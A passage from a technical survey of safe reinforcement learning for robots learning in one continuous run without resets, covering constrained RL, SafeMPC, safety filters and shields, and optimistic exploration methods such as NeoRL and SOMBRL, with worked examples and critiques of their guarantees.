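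expected value of Σ γᵗ × (1 if the state at step t is safe, otherwise 0) ≥ c

The agent then learns from an ordinary reward plus a bonus λ for every step in a safe state. λ rises when measured safety is below c and falls when it is above c.

The choice of c determines how much protection this gives. The paper sets

c = (1 − δ[1 − γᵀ(1 − γ)])/(1 − γ)

and states that the solution then stays safe for T steps with a probability of 1 − δ. That can't be right in general. Take γ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and T = 100. A run that is always safe scores 20, and c is about 19.80. An agent that leaves the safe set for one step, at step 32 of every run, scores 19.81. It satisfies the constraint, yet its probability of staying safe for 100 steps is zero.

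A threshold of 1/(1 − γ) − δγᵀ does work, because any run with a violation by step T loses at least γᵀ. But in this example the threshold is 19.99994 out of a maximum of 20, so an agent could hardly tell from noisy experience whether it was meeting it.

The lack of restarts causes a separate problem, because the constraint and the reward refer to runs from the initial state, but the agent can only measure what happens from its current state. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's updates still point in a useful direction if the two states lead to similar future states. They assume that the environment is ergodic under every policy the agent may use, which means that the effect of the starting state eventually fades. It also has to fade quickly compared with the discounting. If it takes about 50 steps, they suggest a γ of roughly 0.99. The closer the policy gets to the best one,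 the more similar the future states have to be.

A sink state violates this assumption. If a robot falls and can't get up, its future stays different from that of a robot still standing, however long it waits. The proof therefore doesn't cover the accidents that matter most to an agent without resets.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran one experiment, in which a point moved across a simulated square with circular obstacles. The point reached its goal after about 750 steps and spent more than 99% of its time outside the obstacles, as required. It occasionally entered them and could simply move out again. The researchers distinguish learning a safe policy from staying safe while learning it, and they leave guarantees for the latter to future work.

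*SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee for an agent that already has a safe policy. It calculates a region around the policy's network weights in which every policy provably meets the safety requirement on the original task. After each update, it clips any weight outside the region back to the edge. This addresses the kind of collapse seen in Hopper. But the proof covers only the original task, so it doesn't hold if the robot's body or surroundings change. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, which an agent learning from scratch doesn't have.

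## Planning with a guaranteed way back to safe states

A policy that is safe everywhere is hard to find, but many systems have a simple controller that is safe in a small region. For example, a one-line feedback rule can hold a pendulum upright if the pendulum starts nearly upright. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) starts from such a controller. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, lets an MPC planner take the system outside the small region, but only with plans that lead back into it. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extended SafeMPC to reinforcement learning tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*.

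SafeMPC treats constraints as hard limits, whereas the damaged hexapod's planner only paid a penalty for collisions. Its goal is

P(every constraint holds at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. This one probability covers the whole run, however long it lasts. Many other methods limit the risk of each step separately, which is a much weaker promise. An agent with an independent 1% risk at each step has only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation.

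### How wrong the model can be

In SafeMPC, the next state is h(z) + g(z), where z is the current state and action. The function h is a rough physical model the designer already has, such as a model of a pendulum with the wrong mass and no friction. The function g is the difference between the true next state and h(z), and a Gaussian process learns it from data.

A Gaussian process gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. For a safety proof, the true value must also lie within a fixed multiple of σ:

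|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

If the model predicts 1.20 with σ = 0.03 and β = 2, the true value has to be between 1.14 and 1.26. A model whose intervals really do contain the truth this reliably is called calibrated. SafeMPC needs the intervals to hold for all of its predictions at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A sufficient choice is

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here B limits how complicated g can be, as measured by the kernel, and λ is the size of the measurement noise. The term γ measures the most that the data so far could reveal about g, and is not a discount factor. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.6 when γ = 10 and about 4.0 when γ = 50.

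B is the weak point because the designer has to assume it. If the real dynamics contain a sudden jump that the kernel doesn't allow for, the intervals can be wrong without warning. Koller and colleagues note that the theoretical β can be too cautious, and they set it to 2 in their experiments. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases for a single normally distributed prediction, far less than the proof requires for a long run.

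### Enclosing every possible trajectory

The reachable set after k steps contains every state that the system could be in by then, given everything the model leaves open. SafeMPC can't calculate these sets exactly, so it encloses them in ellipsoids:

1. Start from the measured state.
2. Replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around the centre of the current ellipsoid. A linear model turns one ellipsoid into another.
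3. Add a margin for the errors of the model and of the approximation.
4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid, and repeat for the next step.

The margin in each direction is

βσ + L₁l²/2 + L₂l

where l is the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its furthest point. L₁ limits how quickly the slope of h can change, and L₂ limits how quickly g can change. Take β = 2, σ = 0.01, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.5. The margin is 0.02 when the state is known exactly, but 0.075 when l is 0.1. A large ellipsoid therefore tends to produce an even larger one, and after a few steps the enclosure can be too big to be of any use.

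SafeMPC slows this growth with feedback. At each step, its plan specifies an action plus a correction proportional to the difference between the actual and planned states. The planner accepts a plan only if all its ellipsoids stay within the state limits, all its actions stay within the action limits even after correction, and the last ellipsoid fits inside the safe set.

### An example with one number

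Suppose the state is a single number x, and

x′ = x + u + e

where x′ is the next state, u is the action and e is an unknown error of at most 0.05 in either direction. The constraint is that |x| never exceeds 1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5.

In the safe set, the controller u = −0.5x gives x′ = 0.5x + e. From the edge of the set, the next state is at most 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 from zero. The controller therefore keeps the system in the safe set forever.

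If a plan's actions are fixed, the uncertainty grows by 0.05 at every step. If the plan instead uses feedback to correct half of any deviation, each step halves the existing uncertainty and then adds 0.05.

| Steps ahead | Uncertainty with fixed actions | Uncertainty with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.094 |

With fixed actions, the planned final state of a four-step plan must be within 0.30 of zero to guarantee that the real state is within 0.50. With feedback, the planned final state can be anywhere within 0.406 of zero. The gap widens for longer plans. After ten steps with fixed actions, the uncertainty is 0.50 and takes up the entire safe set. With feedback, it never exceeds 0.10, however long the plan is.

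### Why a way back always exists

Suppose the system starts at 0.6 and plans to pass through 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55 before ending at 0.4. With feedback, its final state will be at most 0.494, so the plan ends in the safe set.

The agent executes the first action, and the worst-case error takes the system to 0.85 instead of 0.8. The plan allowed for this error, so if the agent follows the remaining three actions with their corrections, the system will still end up no further out than 0.494. The agent can then add one step of the safe controller, which brings the system to within 0.30. These four steps form a new plan that breaks no constraint and ends in the safe set.

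After the agent executes one action, the rest of the old plan followed by the safe controller is still a safe plan. So if a safe plan exists now, one exists at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The planner will normally replace the leftover plan with something better, but it never has to. The proof only requires that the predictions contain the true states, that the safe controller keeps the system in the safe set, and that there is a safe plan to begin with. An agent that starts in the safe set has such a plan, since it can use the safe controller throughout.

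SafeMPC has a slightly different guarantee. After each step it updates the model and calculates new ellipsoids, which could be larger than the old ones. The optimiser might then reject the rest of the old plan, or fail to find any plan at all. Koller and colleagues don't prove that this never happens. Instead, the algorithm stores the last plan it accepted, and whenever it can't find a new one, it follows the stored plan and then the safe controller. They prove that this keeps the agent safe with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the optimiser never succeeds again, though the agent might not earn much reward.

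The 2018 version assumes that the safe controller never lets the system leave the safe set. The 2019 version lets the system leave temporarily, as long as it breaks no constraint, which makes a suitable controller easier to find. But one extra step of the controller might then end outside the safe set, so the optimiser could also reject the leftover plan for that reason.

### The pendulum and the cart-pole

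In the first experiments, the agent had to learn as much as possible about a simulated pendulum without letting it fall. It began with 25 measurements from the safe controller. At each step, the planner looked for the action with the most uncertain result that still left a way back to safe states. One experiment was a single run of 200 steps without resets.

Koller and colleagues tried return plans of one to five steps, and four worked best. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave the safe set, so the agent soon had little left to learn. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was often too large to fit inside the safe set, which made the agent too cautious at first. A longer return plan therefore gives the agent more room only if the model is accurate enough.

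However, a short return plan covers too few steps to estimate reward well. A car needs only a short plan to check that it can brake, but a much longer one to judge how a turn will affect its later speed. SafeMPC therefore makes two plans at every step: a return plan of T steps, which uses the ellipsoids, and a performance plan of H steps, which uses ordinary predictions and has no safety guarantee. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the agent takes the action with the best predicted result among those that leave it a way back.

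The second task was to drive a simulated cart along a rail while balancing a pole. The cart started at −2 and had to reach 2.6, but the rail ended at 3.0. Koller and colleagues ran each setting six times, with eight 50-step episodes per run, for a total of 48 episodes per setting. The comparison method made only the performance plan, with a limit on the predicted probability of breaking a constraint. It had no safe set or stored plan to fall back on. SafeMPC used two-step return plans.

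| Length of performance plan | Crashes without return plan | Cost without return plan | Crashes with SafeMPC | Cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | Over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The costs are for the last episode and exclude runs that crashed. They appear to be plain sums of the squared distance to the goal, although the paper's formula also multiplies by 0.1. If so, a cart that never moved would have a cost of about 1,080. So with a five-step performance plan, SafeMPC avoided crashing by hardly moving. With a 15-step plan, it never crashed and its cost was only 7% higher than the comparison method's.

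The comparison method crashed for two reasons. A planning horizon of five steps was too short to predict the danger. With 15 steps, the optimiser seemed to have trouble finding a plan, and the method had no fallback. The stored return plan provides one.

These results are encouraging but fairly limited. Zero crashes in 48 episodes is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. The researchers reset the cart after each episode, so only the pendulum experiment tested a continuous run. In the 2019 experiments, they also derived the safe controller from the true dynamics, which a real agent wouldn't know. To keep the calculations manageable, they limited the Gaussian process to 150 data points, far fewer than an agent would collect over a long run.

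### A learned policy with a safety check

This kind of guarantee can work even when a learned policy, rather than the planner, proposes each action. A separate check, called a safety filter, can replace any action that would leave the agent without a way back.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, by Bastani (2019), describes a simple version. Before each action, a shield simulates taking the learned policy's proposed action and then switching to a backup policy. If the backup policy reaches a safe set within a fixed number of steps and no constraint is broken on the way, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy for one step and then checks the learned policy again. The proof is the same as before. If the backup policy can safely bring the agent to the safe set from its current state, it can still do so after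 the agent follows it for one step.

In the running and walking example, the shield would reject the run, because the walking controller can't take over once the robot has started running.

Bastani tested the shield on a cart-pole that had to travel to the right without letting the pole lean more than 0.15 radians. The learned policy had trained on 200-step runs. At that length it was always safe without the shield, and adding the shield only reduced the distance it travelled. On 1,000-step runs, the learned policy alone spent almost none of the time in safe states, while the shielded policy was safe 100% of the time. A policy that looks safe in short episodes can therefore be unsafe in a long run.

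The backup policy had two parts, a learned one that brought the cart to rest and a feedback rule that kept it there. Without the learned part, the cart was safe but hardly moved.

In *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) adjust the policy's proposed action instead of switching to a backup policy. At every step, they solve an MPC problem to find a plan that ends in a safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, they leave it unchanged. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of filter as the conventional one for linear systems.

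Their filter also allows for random noise of unlimited size, such as a strong gust of wind. Ordinary replanning could fail after such a gust because there may be no safe plan from the new state. Wabersich and colleagues instead keep planning from an imaginary, noise-free state, for which a plan always exists, and use feedback to pull the real system towards it. A gust can still push the real state over a limit, but no more often than the designer has allowed.

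The three methods need different things to be true about the dynamics:

| Method | What chooses the action | Dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and colleagues | The planner | No random noise; a known part plus a smooth unknown part | One probability for the whole run |
| Bastani | The learned policy or the backup policy | Known exactly, no random noise | Safe at every step |
| Wabersich and colleagues | The learned policy, with the smallest necessary correction | Roughly linear, with a limit on the model's error; random noise allowed | A separate probability for each step |

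Bastani's guarantee is the strongest but needs an exact model, so it would not cover an agent that is still learning the dynamics. The cart-pole experiment also used an approximation that the proof doesn't strictly allow. The per-step guarantee is the weakest over a long run. With a 98% probability of safety at each step and ten steps a second, it would permit about 12 violations a minute.

Wabersich and colleagues tested a safety filter that planned 30 steps, or 3 seconds, ahead while a simulated car learned to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes without the filter, but never with it. Over 100 repetitions, the filter made learning slightly slower and the final driving slightly worse on average.

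### Whether a filter makes full planning unnecessary

A filter is useful because safety usually requires less foresight than good performance. A learned policy can account for the distant future through its training, so the planner only has to check that the agent can still stop. The policy can also learn from rewards that the agent can measure but can't write as a formula, while an ordinary MPC planner can't use such rewards. The filter works with any policy, and Wabersich and colleagues point out that it could even correct a human driver, much as electronic stability control does.

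But their filter is still a planner, because it solves an MPC problem before every action, with a model, constraints and a safe set. The main thing it leaves out is the reward. Bastani's shield doesn't search for a plan, but it simulates up to 100 steps of the backup policy each time. So this is evidence that an agent can choose its actions without planning, but not that it can stay safe without looking ahead.

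A safety filter that ignores the reward can also reduce how much reward the agent collects. Koller and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along the integers, one step at a time. It starts at 0 and must not go below 0. Position −1 has a reward of 2, position 1 has a reward of 1, and all other positions have 0. A policy that ignores the constraint always tries to go left. The closest safe action is to stay put, so the filter keeps the agent at 0, where it never earns a reward. A planner that considered safety and reward together would move to 1 and stay there, collecting a reward of 1 at every step.

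This example depends on a policy that never learns from the corrections. If the policy kept training with the filter in place, it would learn that trying to go left earns 0 and going right earns 1, and it would switch to going right. Wabersich and colleagues suggest penalizing each correction so that the policy learns to propose safe actions. A filter that blocked an action only when no safe continuation existed would then not reduce long-run reward, because the best safe policy would never trigger it.

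In practice, filters also block safe actions because the model is uncertain or the backup policy is weak. Full planning with the same model and safe set has the same problem. In the one-number example, the planner has to allow for errors of 0.05 even if the real errors never exceed 0.01. So a planner and a well-trained filtered policy are limited to much the same actions. The planner's advantage is that it can pick the best of them immediately, while the policy has to find it by trial and error, which lowers the agent's score if it is scored on its whole life.

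### Neural models and learned filters in 2026

Recent work has tried to replace the Gaussian processes in these methods with neural networks, which handle large datasets better but offer weaker guarantees. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists worst-case safety among the things Gaussian process models can support, but lists only stability results for plain neural network models.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) build a filter called UPSi on an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. With a single state variable, UPSi measures certainty as

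certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement variance is 0.01, the certainty is 0.8. If the disagreement variance rises to 0.12, the certainty falls to 0.25. Every state in a plan must have a certainty above a chosen threshold, which keeps the planner away from states where the model has little data.

Frauenknecht and colleagues first checked the predicted reachable sets on a cart-pole. They simulated 100,000 trajectories, and the sets contained all of them. For this test they assumed known limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics could change. In the learning experiments they dropped this assumption and simplified the calculation, so they lost the formal guarantee. The plans also had no feedback, so their uncertainty grew as it does with fixed actions.

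UPSi broke fewer constraints than an earlier neural filter on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone, and earned about as much reward as MBPO and SAC did without a filter. Solving the planning problem is still slow, and the UPSi paper lists real-time use as future work.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* avoids this delay by training the filter in advance. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call their algorithm Dyna-SAuR. It learns a dynamics model, a control policy and a filter, and it repeats this cycle:

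1. Train the ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far.
2. Train the filter in imagined rollouts until it reliably avoids both failures and states where the model is uncertain.
3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, and collect new data from the environment.

The new data make the model certain about a larger region, so the next filter can allow more.

The filter is a network that divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. When the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the network outputs a number f, which sets the cut-off at 2|f| − 1. For f = 0.25, the agent can use any action from −0.5 upwards, so a proposed action of −0.8 becomes −0.5. For f = 0.75, it can only use actions from 0.5 upwards. A negative f forbids actions at the upper end instead. Training includes a small penalty for large values of |f|, so that the filter forbids no more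 actions than necessary.

In the imagined rollouts, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in a safe and well-known state. If the agent leaves that region, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the rollout ends. At γ = 0.99, a filter that never fails has a value of 100. As with the early-abort check in *Leave no Trace*, a high value does not guarantee safety, since a filter with a value of 80 could still have a 10% chance of immediate failure.

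Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart-pole and on Walker, a two-legged simulated robot with 17 state variables and six motors. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three comparison methods. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart-pole and tied for the most on Walker, but the method with no safety mechanism earned more on both.

This is the best evidence so far that a safety filter can work without planning at the moment of action, using one pass through a network and a small correction. The filter needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no safe controller. It still needs a model to look ahead with during training, and it is safe only where that model is accurate. On the cart-pole, it had at most one failure in each of its ten runs, which is few, but still too many for a robot that nobody can reach. On Walker, the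 region where the model's uncertainty was low grew more slowly, and the reward stopped improving.

Methods that keep an explicit safe set have a different difficulty when the robot moves to a new place. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the set depends on the obstacles. For example, a stopped robot might be safe in an empty corridor but not in front of a moving vehicle. A set that an engineer calculated for one building may be wrong in the next, so the robot has to compute a new one as it moves.

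## Exploring without resets to minimise average cost

SafeMPC uses confidence bounds on the dynamics to guard against the worst case. A planner can instead use such bounds optimistically, by assuming the most favourable dynamics within them. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) take this approach in Nonepisodic Optimistic RL (NeoRL), an algorithm for agents that learn in one continuous run. They prove that the extra cost of learning, averaged over the run, shrinks towards zero, but the proof is much less useful for an agent that can get stuck.

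### Average cost over a single run

NeoRL works with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. The next state is f(x, u) + w, where x is the current state, u is the action and w is Gaussian noise. The agent doesn't know the dynamics f, but it does know the cost c(x, u), which is never negative. It looks for the policy π with the lowest average cost:

A(π) = expected value of [c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1})] / T, as T grows without limit

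Discounting would make the agent explore too little. Suppose an experiment adds 150 to the cost once and then saves 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the saving is worth only about 100, so a discounting agent would skip the experiment. An agent that minimises average cost would run it, however large the one-time cost, as long as it is finite.

Fixed episodes don't suit this setting either, because an episodic score ignores the state each policy leaves the system in for the next. A policy could do well for 200 steps but leave the system in a state that makes the next 200 go badly.

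Sukhija and colleagues use regret to measure the extra cost an agent incurs while learning. The regret R_T is the expected total cost over the first T steps minus T × A(π\*), where π\* is the best policy for the true dynamics.

### Planning with the most favourable dynamics

NeoRL uses the same kind of confidence bounds as SafeMPC and treats a function f as plausible if all its predictions lie within βσ of the mean prediction μ. It then picks the policy and plausible f that together give the lowest average cost.

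Suppose a familiar route has a cost of 5 per step, and the model's best guess for an unfamiliar route is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 9. A planner that uses the best guess always takes the familiar route, so it never collects data on the other one. NeoRL plans with the lowest plausible cost, 3, and tries the unfamiliar route. If the true cost is 4, the agent's cost falls by 1 per step from then on. If it is 8, the agent incurs an extra 3 per step until the data rule out costs below 5, and then it returns to the familiar route.

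An optimistic agent therefore explores places where it is uncertain and where what it learns could improve its behaviour. It ignores a route whose cost is at least 6, however uncertain the exact cost is. But this argument assumes that the agent can return from the places it explores.

### When the agent updates its model

NeoRL keeps the same policy for a stretch of steps, then updates the model and chooses a new policy. It can't switch too often, because rapid switching between controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable. The proof therefore requires a minimum stretch of

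H₀ > log(C_u/C_l) / log(1/ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the system's "energy" that can remain after one step, not counting a fixed amount that each step may add. The ratio C_u/C_l limits how much the energy measures of two policies can differ in the same state. With a ratio of 4 and ρ = 0.9, each policy must run for at least 14 steps.

In the conference version, Sukhija and colleagues doubled the length of each stretch. Starting from 14 steps, ten stretches cover 14,322 steps, and the last one alone takes up 7,168. In a later revision, Sukhija and colleagues instead end a stretch once the agent has gathered enough information. At each step they add up

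log(1 + model variance / noise variance)

over all state variables, and they update when the running total passes log 2, or after H₀ steps if that is later. With one state variable and a noise variance of 0.01, a model variance of 0.001 leads to an update after 8 steps. If the model variance is only 0.0001, it takes 70 steps. The agent thus updates often in unfamiliar states and rarely in familiar ones.

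### Computing the plan with MPC

Finding the policy with the lowest average cost over all plausible dynamics is too hard for most nonlinear systems. In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues use MPC instead. The planner predicts each next state as

μ(x, u) + βσ(x, u)η + w

where η is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each state variable. Before noise, η = −1 gives the lower end of the confidence interval and η = 1 the upper end. The planner searches over u and η together, as if it could also control the errors of its own model. The numbers in η, called hallucinated controls, have no effect on the real system.

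The search method, iCEM, samples many sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. For the pendulum, it runs ten rounds, drawing 500 sequences of 20 steps and keeping the best 50 in each round. Hallucinated controls make the search much larger for complex robots. A simulated soft arm has 12 actions and 58 state variables, so a 20-step plan contains 1,400 numbers instead of 240.

The tested algorithm also updates its model at fixed intervals, every 10 steps in most tasks, and uses a hand-set β of 1 or 2. Its plans cover 20 to 50 decisions and have no terminal value, so it minimises a short-term cost rather than the average cost in the theory. The regret proof doesn't cover this version.

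### The regret bound

For the theoretical algorithm with Gaussian process models, Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

β_T √(T Γ_T)

T is the number of steps so far. β_T is the width of the confidence bounds, in standard deviations, after T steps. Γ_T is the maximum information gain, which is the most that T noisy measurements could reveal about the dynamics if someone chose them as informatively as possible:

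Γ_T = largest possible value of ½ log det(I + K/σ²)

K holds the kernel values between the measured points, det is the determinant and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 0.01 and a kernel value of 1 between a point and itself, one measurement gives ½ log 101, or 2.31. A second measurement adds only 0.34 if it is at the same point, but another 2.31 if it is far enough away that the kernel value between the two points is 0. Γ_T grows slowly if the dynamics are smooth, because each measurement gives a lot of information about nearby points.

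β_T grows in proportion to √Γ_T, so the bound is of order Γ_T√T. If this grows more slowly than T, regret is sublinear, and regret per step falls to zero. For example, a regret of 10√T would be 1 per step after 100 steps, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. The average cost of the whole run, including its early mistakes, then approaches the best possible. The total regret can still grow forever, and the bound puts no limit on how bad any single step can be.

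Whether the bound is sublinear depends on the kernel. It is sublinear for the common squared exponential kernel, which suits very smooth dynamics, because Γ_T grows like (log T)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the total number of state and action variables. For the rougher Matérn kernels, whose smoothness is set by a number ν, the bound is sublinear only if d is less than 2ν. With ν = 2.5, d can be at most four.

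Even in the smooth case, the bound is informative only for very long runs. With four variables, and leaving out the constants, (log T)⁵√T falls below T only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, so the bound can't explain good results after 1,000 steps.

An earlier MPC method that explored first and exploited later had a regret bound of order T^(2/3), according to Sukhija and colleagues. It relied on a stronger stability assumption and on inputs known in advance to produce informative data. It also measured regret against an MPC controller that knew the dynamics, which is a weaker standard than the best average cost.

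### Why the bound holds

The proof combines optimism with the fact that an uncertain step also provides information:

1. The plausible dynamics include the true ones with high probability. The average cost that NeoRL predicts for its chosen pair is therefore no higher than that of π\*. So regret is at most the amount by which the real costs exceed the optimistic prediction.
2. The real costs exceed the prediction only because the system moves to a different state from the one that the optimistic dynamics predict. The distance between the two is at most a multiple of βσ.
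3. The effect of being in a different state fades with time, so one wrong prediction adds only a limited amount to all later costs. The regret from each step is at most a constant times βσ.
4. The squared uncertainties along the run add up to at most a constant times Γ_T. If T numbers have squares that add up to Γ_T, the numbers themselves add up to at most √(TΓ_T). Multiplying by β_T gives the bound.

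Each change of policy also adds a limited cost, but there are few enough changes that the order of the bound stays the same.

Step 4 works only if the agent updates its model soon after gathering new information, and the doubling rule doesn't ensure this. The last stretch between updates can take up half the run, and the agent could spend all of it in a state it had never visited before. The same large uncertainty would then be counted thousands of times. The conference version took this step from an analysis of episodic learning, whereas the revision proves it for the information-based rule, so the later proof is more convincing.

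### Eight experiments without resets

Sukhija and colleagues tested NeoRL in seven simulated environments, running each experiment with ten random seeds. In one environment, a pendulum, they tried both a Gaussian process and an ensemble of ten neural networks. The others, all with ensembles, were a cart-pole, a car in a valley (MountainCar), a reaching arm, a swimmer with 28 state variables, a racing car and the soft arm. The simulator never reset any of them. The comparison methods used the same kind of models and the same search, but different predictions:

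| Method | Dynamics used for planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NeoRL | Most favourable within the bounds | Reached the optimal average cost in all eight experiments |
| NePETS | Average over random draws from the model | Better than NeMean, but failed to reach the optimum in MountainCar |
| NeTS | One randomly drawn model | Similar to NePETS, and also failed in MountainCar |
| NeMean | Mean prediction | Worst overall, failing on the pendulum and in MountainCar |

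NeoRL also had the lowest regret throughout. It typically needed about 1,000 steps, though the swimmer's runs lasted around 20,000.

MountainCar shows most clearly why optimism helps. Each step spent away from the goal incurs a cost of 100, plus 0.1 times the square of the motor command. If no plan is predicted to reach the goal, leaving the motor off has the lowest predicted cost. An optimistic planner can find plausible dynamics under which the car reaches the goal, so it attempts the plan and collects the missing data. An agent that never reached the goal would incur a cost of about 100,000 over 1,000 steps.

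These experiments are good evidence that an agent without resets should explore deliberately. They don't show that the agent has to plan each action, because every method compared is a planner, as with the hexapod. The tasks are also forgiving, since the agent can try again if the pendulum swings down or the car rolls back into the valley.

In another test, the agent had to keep a pole balanced, and the simulator reset it whenever the pole fell. All four methods learned the task, but NeoRL needed the fewest resets. Exploring can therefore reduce total failures by making learning faster, though this is little help if the first failure is permanent.

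### Do the assumptions rule out a sink state?

The theory assumes that the dynamics and all policies are continuous, so a small change in the state or action can't cause a sudden jump in the result. A foot hitting the ground can break this assumption. Continuous dynamics can still have sinks, since a robot can slide smoothly into a ditch.

The second main assumption is bounded energy. Every policy must have an energy function V that is large when the state is far from the origin and satisfies

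expected V after the next step ≤ ρV + K

with ρ below 1. If ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, an energy of 100 falls to at most 91 on average after one step, and in the long run the average energy is at most 10. This stops speeds and distances from growing without limit. Sukhija and colleagues show that if the motors have limited strength and the dynamics are uniformly continuous, it is enough for one policy to meet the condition, because all the others then meet it too.

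A robot lying on the floor meets the condition easily, because it isn't going anywhere. Bounded energy therefore doesn't exclude a sink either.

The noise rules out failures the robot can never recover from, at least formally. The theory adds Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to every state variable at every step, so a single disturbance always has some chance of putting a fallen robot back on its feet. Sukhija and colleagues use this to prove that the effect of the starting state eventually fades under every policy, so a policy's average cost is the same wherever it begins.

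The chance can be absurdly small. The proof measures how quickly the system forgets using

α = 2⁻ᵐ exp(−B²/σ²)

where m is the number of state variables, σ is the noise level and B limits how far from the origin the next state can be before noise. For m = 2, B = 1 and σ = 0.1, α is about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The constant in the regret bound includes a factor larger than 1/α, which here is more than 10⁴⁴. The bound can therefore remain true while the robot lies on the floor for longer than the age of the universe.

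So the assumptions rule out sinks that are inescapable in theory, but still allow sinks the robot would never escape in practice. If the real disturbances are too weak to free the robot, the noise assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Nguyen and Cheng warn that theory for a single endless run usually assumes there are no absorbing states, and their warning applies here too. An agent that can call for help fits the theory better, because the rescue becomes part of the dynamics.

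NeoRL has no safety constraint, and optimism can make an agent less careful. In the running and walking example, if the data didn't rule out that the robot could run forever, an optimistic planner would choose to run and would learn that this assumption was wrong only when the robot fell.

### Replacing the search over dynamics with a bonus

The search over plausible dynamics is NeoRL's main practical weakness. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, call the exact algorithm intractable and replace this search with a simpler calculation. Their method plans with the mean prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

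score = sum over the plan of [reward + λ × model uncertainty]

In the example with two routes, the agent tries the unfamiliar one if its bonus is worth more than 1 per step, the difference between the best guesses of 6 and 5. The agent never explores deliberately when λ = 0, and when λ is very large it only explores.

This is still optimistic. The error in a policy's predicted return is at most a multiple of the uncertainty along its path, so with a large enough λ, the score is at least as high as the true return. For a single run without resets, the regret bound is of order Γ_T^(3/2)√T, which is worse than NeoRL's by a factor of √Γ_T. The proof relies on NeoRL's assumptions, so it has the same difficulty with sinks.

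SOMBRL, the simpler method, outperformed NeoRL in tests without resets on the pendulum and MountainCar, using Gaussian process models and five seeds. NeoRL in turn outperformed the methods without optimism. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues attribute SOMBRL's advantage over NeoRL to the difficulty of NeoRL's search. In the episodic versions of these tests, the search with hallucinated controls took about three times as much computing time.

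The bonus also works without planning each action. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues added it to MBPO and Dreamer, which train policies inside a learned model. With MBPO, it worked on a humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 actions, where hallucinated controls would more than quadruple how many numbers the agent must choose at each step. With Dreamer, it learned from images. On a real remote-controlled car, the agent with the bonus learned a parking manoeuvre with a drift in 20 attempts. Without the bonus, it succeeded in only one of five runs and learned to stay where it was in the other four. These larger tests show that the method scales when training is split into episodes, but they didn't test it in a single run.

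*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another way to avoid searching for the most favourable model. Its algorithm builds on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from those that fit the data and acts as if it were true. NeTS works on the same principle, but the newer algorithm also adds deliberate disturbances to make the data more informative. It has a regret guarantee for nonlinear systems with continuous states and actions, provided they are dissipative. Dissipativity is a property from control theory that limits how much energy a system can store from its inputs but, like bounded energy, doesn't ensure that a fallen robot can get up.

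## Learning unknown dynamics safely on one continuous run

NeoRL explores on one continuous run but has no safety constraint. SafeMPC always keeps a way back to safe states, but its proof doesn't show that the agent will learn enough to earn a good reward. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues combine the two approaches in the SageDynX algorithm (*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, 2025). The agent carries out only plans that are safe under every plausible version of the dynamics, and it gathers data wherever a plan with higher reward might exist. They prove that the agent stays safe and ends up with a nearly optimal policy without resets, and they know of no earlier analysis that does this for unknown dynamics.

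As in NeoRL, the next state is an unknown function f(x, u) plus noise, but here the noise η never exceeds a known limit η̃. The agent knows the constraints in advance, such as the edges of a track. As in SafeMPC, a Gaussian process gives an interval for every prediction. A function counts as plausible only if it lies inside the current intervals and all earlier ones, so the set of plausible functions can shrink but never grow. The interval's width w at a given state and action measures the model uncertainty there.

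### Three sets of policies

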